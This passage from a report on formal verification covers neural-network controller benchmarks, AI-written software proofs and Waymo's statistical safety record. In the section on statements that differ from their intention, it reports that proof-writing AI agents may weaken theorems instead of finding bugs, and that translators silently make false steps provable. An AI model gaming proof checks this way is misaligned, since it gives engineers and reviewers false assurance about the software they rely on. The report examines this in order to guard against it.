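The test problems came from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, unchanged from 2025. They include a collision-avoidance system that switches between nine networks, which is not among CLIPPER's tests. Akinwande and colleagues drew 12 problems from nine systems. The table shows times in seconds for the eight problems whose specifications hold. A dash means the tool reached no conclusion or does not support the problem.

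| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
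| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |

In the other four problems the specification is false, so the researchers only compared how quickly and tightly the tools could enclose the reachable states. CLIPPER handled all four, for a total of 10 out of 12. CORA solved eight, immrax seven, and three other tools four each. CLIPPER solved every problem that any other tool solved. The tools most like CLIPPER, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, took between 3.5 and more than 1,000 times as long as it did on the problems they support.

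CORA was more precise, producing the smallest final enclosure on six problems to CLIPPER's two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's use of boxes. In the unicycle and navigation problems, the vehicle turns, which rotates the set of possible states. This causes a wrapping effect in CLIPPER, which has to split more often to compensate. CORA uses more flexible shapes, but they require more computation as the number of variables grows. CORA reached no conclusion about a model aircraft with 12 state variables, whose possible states CLIPPER enclosed in 14.6 seconds.

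All these results are for motion modeled in time steps of between 0.05 and 1 second. The proofs do not cover what happens between steps, or the difference between the modeled motion and the machine's true motion. The researchers also adapted tools built for continuous motion to work with time steps, so the ranking might be different for continuous motion.

### Where the errors came from

On all 12 problems, CLIPPER split only the ranges of state variables, never neurons. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the controllers are small and most of the error that matters comes from the equations of motion. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were undecided during the first pass with boxes. Each of the other 493 stayed either on or off across all the states in the enclosures, so it added no error of its own.

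Deleting half of those 500 neurons would therefore mostly remove neurons that already cause no difficulty. Comparing problems also suggests that a controller's size is a poor predictor of verification time. CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds on the cart on a spring, whose controller has 300 ReLU neurons, and over 1,000 times as long on the standard navigation problem, whose controller has 128. The cart's equations contain a single sine, whereas the navigating robot's multiply its speed by the sine and cosine of its heading. The comparison is rough, because the navigation problem also has more steps and a stricter specification.

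For controllers like these, engineers might gain more by restricting the task, though the paper does not test this. A smaller set of starting states helps because errors from nonlinear equations shrink faster than the set does. In the boat example, halving the range cut the error to a quarter. A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps for errors to grow. Slower motion can also help. If a vehicle's heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians, a 0.2-second step adds about 3 centimetres of sideways uncertainty at 1.5 metres per second, but only 1 centimetre at 0.5 metres per second. However, the slower vehicle needs three times as many steps to cover the same distance, so driving slowly helps most when the specification covers a fixed length of time.

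The count of splits overstates the evidence that the physics is harder to verify than the controller. Splitting a state variable's range also narrows the controller's inputs, so it tightens the bounds on the network as well as on the physics. The seven undecided neurons are more direct evidence, but they come from one controller and a very small set of starting states, with the unicycle's position known to within 5 centimetres in each direction.

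A controller's behaviour can also affect verification time, even if its size stays the same. The two navigation problems have the same equations of motion and network layout, but the developers trained the second controller to be robust. This cut CLIPPER's time from 865 seconds to 106 and CORA's from 265 to 7, probably because a robust controller reacts less sharply to small differences in position, so neighbouring paths stay close together.

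None of the six tools solved the docking problem, even though its equations of motion are linear and the neural network controller is the only nonlinear part of the loop. The speed limit in the specification is also nonlinear. The controller has 512 neurons with a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU, and the spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 metres across.

### When the network is the bottleneck

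The clearest evidence for premise 2 comes from the same paper's experiment with a car that must brake for a stopped obstacle. The state has only two variables, distance and speed, and the equations of motion are linear. The part that is hard to verify is a large network that combines an image generator, which stands in for the camera, with the controller that turns the image into a braking force.

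In earlier work, Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They used simulations to search each cell for crashes and tried to prove the rest safe by joining several control steps into one network. The joined network grows with every step, and they could not join more than three. For one version of the system, this left 3,868 cells that they could neither prove safe nor show to be unsafe.

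CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells, but 1,105 of them needed no analysis of the network. The controller can brake but not accelerate, and drag also slows the car, so if the car would stop in time without braking, it is safe whatever the network does. Bounding the network's output settled only the other 11, and 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the grid, remain unsettled. The image experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

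Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits. CLIPPER can make them, but its rule for choosing splits did not select any here either. A smaller or better-behaved vision network could plausibly help with this system, but simplifying the equations of motion could hardly help. Premise 2 therefore holds for large networks that process images, but not for many small ones that receive positions and speeds as numbers.

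### Trading generality for scale

Engineers can also reduce the cost by asking a narrower question. Manganaris and colleagues compare three families of methods in their survey of February 2026:

| Method | What it can prove | How well it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction, which divides the states into cells and model-checks them | Almost any pattern of events over time, such as "visit both offices again and again" | Poorly, because the number of cells explodes |
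| Reachability analysis | That the machine reaches one region and avoids another | Better, though mostly shown on small simulated systems |
| Certificate functions | That the machine stays in a safe region or settles at a target | Well |

The number of state variables can account for most of the computation that verification needs, whatever the controller. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a form of reachability analysis, finds the states from which a machine can stay safe even under worst-case disturbances. Its traditional version calculates a value for every point on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

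A certificate function avoids computing the reachable set at all. One kind, a barrier certificate, is a formula B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

Together they imply that the machine never reaches an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of steps.

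B(x) = x² − 4 works for the boat at the mark, with the current included. The boat starts between 1 and 2 metres east, where B is between −3 and 0. At the rocks and beyond, x² is at least 9, so B is at least 5. For the third condition, the new position 0.5x + 0.1x² equals x(0.5 + 0.1x). When x is between −2 and 2, the factor in brackets is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the boat ends the step at most 1.4 metres from the mark, and B is at most 1.4² − 4 = −2.04. The condition would hold even if waves pushed the boat up to 0.6 metres further at every step.

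This proof covers a single step from every position within 2 metres, so no error builds up. But it shows only that the boat stays off the rocks. To show that the boat also settles at the mark, an engineer needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the machine reaches its target. Here x² works, because without waves it falls by at least half at every step.

For a real robot, finding a suitable formula is the hard part. Many researchers train a neural network on examples of the machine's motion to act as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues warn that such a network may violate the conditions at states between the examples, or may be unable to represent any valid certificate. Researchers therefore use a solver to search for states that violate the conditions, and retrain the network if it finds any. The solver needs equations for the machine's motion and has to analyse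 both the certificate network and the controller, so the physics and the network both add to the computation again.

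## Specifications, models and proofs written by AI

A barrier certificate is hard to find but easy to check, and so are most mathematical proofs. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so even an unreliable language model can write the proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs easy to produce and to shift the difficulty to defining the specification. By autumn 2026, several groups had produced enough proofs to test that prediction. If the prediction is right, engineers have less reason to simplify a controller before verifying it.

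### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They describe the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes the input to the library.

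Claude's task was to prove that a program that had not crashed so far would not crash on any input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. The work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

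The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The proof assistant Rocq checked all the lines automatically, so no person had to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code. It found no proof for other entry points.

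Even with AI writing the proofs, Anthropic and Theorem worked in a simplified setting. Each proof covers a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much these differences can matter. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyse.

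### Which cost has fallen

People who call verification too expensive may mean the effort of finding a proof, the computation needed to explore the states, or the work of stating the right property of the right model. AI has clearly reduced the effort of finding proofs. Anthropic writes that such proofs used to take experts years.

A proof can sometimes make a model checker's list of states unnecessary, although AI doesn't shorten the list itself. Under the corrected rule, the survey boat surveys a block only if it has at least three units of fuel. A block uses at most two, so at least one unit remains for the trip home. If the boat also leaves base with at least two units, it is never adrift. This argument is the same length for a tank of four units or a million, whereas a model checker would take far longer on the larger tank.

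Neural networks often offer no such shortcut. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is wrong, this means that some true properties of such networks have no short proof for an AI to find. AI can still help with exploration by improving the tools, as it did when researchers used a coding assistant to build Vibecheck, a competition verifier.

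Specifying and modelling a system has always been separate work from proving it correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that experts spent years on the specification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof of full correctness, before any proof mattered. They think specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

The large proof projects of autumn 2026 deal with file-handling libraries, encrypted messaging and similar software. None of them verifies the controller of a robot or vehicle, and no other project on this scale seems to have done so. The methods would suit some parts of a robot. Benjumea and colleagues, for example, proved that a model of their orchestrator sends only zero speeds after a stop request, and an AI could plausibly prove the same of the compiled program. But a controller runs indefinitely, often in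 several threads, and has to meet deadlines. And a proof that software never crashes doesn't show that it will steer a boat clear of rocks.

### When the model differs from the machine

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from a particular model, but the checker cannot determine whether that model matches the running system. This is a bigger problem when an AI writes the model as well as the proof.

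Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested how well AI can model real software. They used eleven systems, from a 213-line lock in an operating system to the 5,360 lines of ZooKeeper in which servers elect a leader. The AI wrote each model in TLA+, a language for describing states and transitions. If the model ran without errors, Cheng and colleagues checked it against the real code:

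1. They added logging to the code and recorded what it did.
2. A model checker tested whether each recorded sequence was a possible path through the model.
3. The conformance score was the share of the code's actions that the recordings covered without a mismatch.

If the code had 12 actions and 6 of them passed, the score would be 50 percent.

The leading AIs did well on the lock but poorly on large systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that formal models written by frontier AIs scored near 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on conformance. When Claude had to model the code that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In a model of ZooKeeper, the AI stored votes in a set, so when a server switched its vote from candidate A to candidate B, the model kept both votes. The real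 program would keep only the vote for B.

Newer AI models may score higher, but even a score of 100 percent would cover only the recorded runs. An AI-written model could match all of those runs and still omit a rare failure. For example, if the AI leaves out the branch that handles a failed sensor, the proof succeeds without checking that branch.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer a program that translates code into a model by fixed rules. When engineers find a mistake in a rule, they can correct it for every program at once. Izzo's script for LISA works this way, so one repair would be enough to make it distinguish "this belief has just changed" from "this belief is true". Engineers can also run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors with little effort but does not prove that the two are equivalent.

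A proof about compiled code doesn't require modeling the programming language or trusting the compiler, but it still requires modeling the processor and operating system. Leip's proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. The blogger kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, had Claude attack a compression library that an AI had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. In about 105 million test runs, Claude found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proof assumed that the runtime was correct.

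Verifying a robot also requires a model of the plant (the physical robot and its surroundings), and no program can translate the sea or a loose gravel path into equations. The equations for Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot left out effects such as wheel slip, so the physical robot strayed much further from its path than the simulated one. Even a perfect proof about the guard's compiled code would not have prevented this.

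### When the statement differs from the intention

A theorem can also be useless even if it is true of the right model. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, studied AI systems that translate ordinary mathematical reasoning into formal statements. The researchers changed correct steps to make them wrong, then checked whether the formal versions also became false.

One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51." The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A system called Kimina translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. When the step contained the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly let x be any real number.

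Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four systems trained specifically for translation did it often, and the better they were at translating correct steps, the more often they did it. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less often. The test detects only mistakes that change whether a statement is true, so it gives a lower limit on how often the translations are wrong.

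A robot's specification can be empty in the same way. The Safe-ROS stopping property, for example, would be empty if its checking environment never produced the belief "too close". Engineers can guard against this by also requiring a proof that the condition can occur.

That precaution doesn't catch every weak statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded range reaches a maximum. A faithful translation is "there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point". If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "every", the result is "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as high", which is true of any function because the two points can be the same. Similarly, a captain can choose a port before knowing the forecast if "there is a port that the boat can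 reach in any weather", but not if the only guarantee is that "in any weather, there is a port that the boat can reach".

Even a sensible theorem can leave out most of what people want. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof language, describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, within a size limit. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this theorem. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that no compressor produced.

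AI may make such weak statements more common. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

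One safeguard is to settle the specification before the search for a proof begins. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), people guide the agent that writes the specification, and the agents that write proofs must prove the approved version. Another safeguard is to compare the specification with a description that other people have already agreed on. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft engineers keep each formal specification close to the wording of the published standard, so that reviewers can read the two side by side. The engineers also run the specification on official test cases. Cryptography has exact standards to copy from, but no such standard exists for a driving requirement like "drive considerately near a school".

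### A pedestrian in pixels

Both gaps are widest in perception. Suppose a car's specification is that it never hits a pedestrian. Engineers can express "never" in temporal logic and "hits" in terms of positions, but nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is why engineers train neural networks to detect them. The goal of sorting is much easier to state than the program is to write, but a usable formula that picked out exactly the images with a pedestrian in them would already be a perfect detector.

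A specification could define a pedestrian by the pixels in a camera image, but that definition may not capture what people mean by the word. It could instead define a pedestrian as a human body at a certain position. The proof would then need a model of the street and the camera to describe how that body turns into pixels, through clothing, rain, headlights and the lens, and that model may be wrong.

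A proof about avoiding pedestrians therefore rests on an assumption about perception, just as proofs about an agent's choices take its beliefs as given. Engineers can state the assumption explicitly as an error rate for the detector. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to react. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But misses are often correlated, because a person in dark clothes at night is hard to detect in every frame. If the detector fails to detect one pedestrian in 200 in any frame and misses the others in about 0.5 percent of frames, its overall miss rate is still about 1 percent, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is about 0.5 percent.

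Without any assumption about independence, engineers can prove from the error rate only that the chance of missing all ten frames is at most 1 percent. The rate also comes from test images, so it may be wrong for a city with different streets or weather.

Farrell and colleagues recommend contracts between components, which state the assumption as an obligation. For example, the perception software might have to report every pedestrian within 40 metres in 0.2 seconds, and the planner would have to avoid everyone the software reports. Engineers can try to prove that the planner meets its obligation, but they can only test the perception software because "pedestrian" is still undefined.

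A designer can sometimes replace that word with something measurable. The guard that Bansal and colleagues describe detects any obstacle of sufficient height in laser-scanner data, whether it is a person or a bin. This allows a precise contract, but a less useful one. A child about to run out from the kerb is not yet in the car's way, and if the car slowed down for every roadside object of sufficient height, it would also slow down for bins.

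Engineers can also avoid a general definition by working with examples. A person labels an image as containing a pedestrian, and a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same for every image in a small region around it. The image-classification questions in the verification competition allowed each pixel to change by 2 or 8 steps out of 255. If a pedestrian in a dark coat (pixel value 40) walks past a pale wall (pixel value 200) and the coat moves sideways by one pixel between frames, the values at its edge change by 160 steps, so the next frame lies outside the proved region.

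An image generator, like those used in the tests with the taxiing aircraft and the braking car, gives a larger region that can include such movements. But the proof then depends on how closely the generator's images match those from a real camera.

Better provers would let us check larger regions and more complicated planners, but they would not supply the missing definition. An AI could propose one, though people would still have to judge it by looking at examples, much as they judge a detector now.

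### What people still have to review

The effort of proving things about ordinary code is now a weaker reason to keep that code simple. If an AI can write 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction, an engineer no longer needs to cut a planner's features just to save experts months of work. Simplicity still matters here, since Claude failed to prove some of its targets and Leip's team found x86 code much harder than RISC-V code. But this reason for simplifying will probably weaken further as AI improves.

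People still have to review what a proof rests on. Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to prove security properties of software for the messaging service Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Reviewing the 26,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take about 130 hours. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that in its own experiment, the trusted part was harder to write than the proofs.

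Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that a proof covers every case, so a mistake in any definition can invalidate it. Other researchers scrutinized older verified systems such as seL4 for years. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, but the number of reviewers has not grown as much.

These reviewers need a simple specification with simple assumptions more than they need a simple controller. The RSS rule for a safe gap can constrain a planner with millions of lines of code, yet the rule is one formula with a few parameters that people can debate. By contrast, the one-line controller "brake for pedestrians" depends on assumptions about perception that are hard to state. Simplifying a controller helps the reviewer if it removes assumptions, for example by making a guard rely on measured distances instead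 of recognised objects. Simplification that only shortens the code mostly saves work that an AI can now do.

Keles also wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties they proved. For a car, an honest claim might be that its braking program keeps a safe gap if the scanner measures distances correctly, the road is dry, and the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Engineers would then need evidence, mostly from tests and measurements, of how often those conditions hold.

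## Statistical evidence when behaviour cannot be listed

Measurements can check the assumptions behind a proof, but they can also be evidence of safety in their own right. A driverless car's record is such evidence if the car has gone far enough with few enough crashes, even though nobody has listed the situations it met. The first premise of the argument for simplification is that strong assurance requires covering every behaviour the specification concerns. Whether statistical evidence contradicts that premise depends on the claim. A large sample can support a claim about an average, such as that the car injures people less often than human drivers do, but it cannot prove a claim about every case, such as that the car never enters a closed lane.

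### What makes behaviour hard to list

A machine's behaviour is hard to list when nobody can write down in advance a finite set of cases that includes every situation it can meet and its response to each. The six-state boat is easy to list. A driverless car on a public road is not, for five reasons:

- Its surroundings are open. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, from the US road-safety regulator, describes how an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026.
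- Its inputs are continuous. Between any two distances to the car in front there is always a third.
- Its responses are learned. Developers can run a neural network on any input they choose, but its weights don't tell them what it will do on the others.
- Other road users react. A cyclist may brake because the car edged forward, so the next situation depends on what the car just did.
- Its software changes, and a list that was right for one release may be wrong for the next.

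Formal methods can handle some of these difficulties. Reachability analysis groups continuous inputs into a finite number of sets, verifiers can cover every response of some networks, and a safe-distance rule is based on an assumed limit on how hard other drivers brake. Engineers can also repeat a proof for each new release. Open surroundings are the hardest, because a method can group only the situations its model contains.

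### From miles to a bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If p is so high that this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record over n miles is good evidence against it. The highest value of p that the record does not rule out in this way is the 95 percent upper limit:

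e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) compared driverless cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 3/n to be that low, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, so test driving alone could not establish it before release.

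The zero-death test is severe. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, and has only a 5 percent chance of none. A car with half the human death rate has a 22 percent chance. Each death increases the distance needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to bring the upper limit down to the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
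| 3 | 711 million |

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Over 5 billion miles, the human death rate would give about 55 deaths, and a rate 20 percent lower would give about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by its square root, 6.6, so the gap of 11 is just large enough for 95 percent confidence.

Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND report puts the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 including unreported ones. The 3/n rule then gives 1.6 million or 0.8 million miles, in line with Bishop's figure. Bishop reasons that driverless cars will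 still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. But crash rates only indicate death rates if driverless cars have a similar mix of mild and severe crashes to human-driven cars. A car that avoids minor crashes but occasionally fails to brake at speed would have a high death rate despite its low crash rate.

The rule also assumes that the miles are independent, that the software stays the same and that future driving resembles past driving. Changing the software can invalidate most of the evidence. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks. Each release covers 40 million miles, so even if there are no deaths, the rule can only show that the release's death rate is at most 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

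New releases do introduce new faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered releases from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November, so miles driven before August could not have revealed the fault. The fix may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating further school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

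### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had on surface streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
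|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the comparison group. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article,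 reports an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes looks open to challenge. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

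IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, supports the general finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports one by one and kept those that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

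*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind that announcement, also helps explain the last row of the table. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. A car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but it can't control how closely the driver behind follows.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent. Critics also point out that the comparison group includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how the cars compare with an alert, sober driver. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data for that comparison, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles,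 in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer raises the more basic objection that the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo acknowledges that it pools data from different releases, and says that separating them would leave too few crashes per release for firm conclusions. Recent releases carry the most weight in the pooled data because the fleet has grown.

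The evidence on injuries is therefore strong without a list of behaviours. The first premise is false as a general statement, because people can have good reason to trust an average even if nobody has derived it from the car's design.

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes. If none was fatal, the 95 percent upper limit on the cars' death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate. If each killed one person, the cars' observed rate is itself about the national rate. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. The large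 fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but only if such crashes turn fatal about as often as they do with human drivers.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in California in November 2025. A year later, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA in 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June.

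*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two cases that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

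On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

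None of this affected the safety figures, which exclude freeways and count crashes. A car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone adds to the mileage but not to the crash count. The 82 percent reduction is therefore compatible with the DMV's order.

The incidents also undermine the assumption that miles are independent. Twelve of the thirteen entries in April and May happened on two days, five on one and seven on the other. Cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same closure, so thirteen failures amount to perhaps three independent events. Similarly, fifty cars passing one well-marked closure correctly is hardly better evidence than one car doing so.

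By November, construction zones were no longer unforeseen. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had already pointed out that they are a daily feature of American freeways. But the engineers apparently could not list every form that a closure takes, such as signs on a ramp, cones with gaps between them, or a line of patrol cars. A planner that obeys the short rule "Never enter a closed lane" may be easy to verify, but the proof would assume that the car recognises the closure, and the cars did not always do so.

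The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it allows them back on freeways. Total mileage is weak evidence of this. Under the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures, without a car entering any of them, to show that its cars enter at most one in 1,000. If a car met a closure once every 10,000 miles, that would take 30 million miles of freeway driving on unchanged software.

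### What simulation adds

Most real miles are uneventful, so engineers use simulation to concentrate on eventful situations. In scenario coverage, they list the features of a situation and test combinations of them. Suppose a car that cuts in can have 10 speeds, 10 gaps and 10 sideways speeds, in 4 kinds of weather and 3 kinds of light. That makes 12,000 combinations. Testing every pair of values takes far fewer runs, though at least 100, because speed and gap alone form 100 pairs. This finds failures that depend on two conditions but may miss one that needs three, such as cones, a gap between them and another hazard that the car is steering away from. Neither approach tests a feature that is missing from the list.

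To estimate how often a rare failure happens, engineers can create its preconditions on purpose and then correct the result for how rare those preconditions are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once in 10,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in 1 percent of these cases. The rate is then one collision per million miles, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million miles to record 100 collisions. If every run begins with a pedestrian stepping out, about 10,000 runs are enough. The engineers then multiply the observed 1 percent by 1/10,000 to get the collision rate per mile.

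How often pedestrians step out has to be measured on real streets. If the estimate assumes once in 10,000 miles but pedestrians actually step out once in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. A search program can find failures faster by adjusting each scenario to bring the car closer to a crash, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often such conditions occur.

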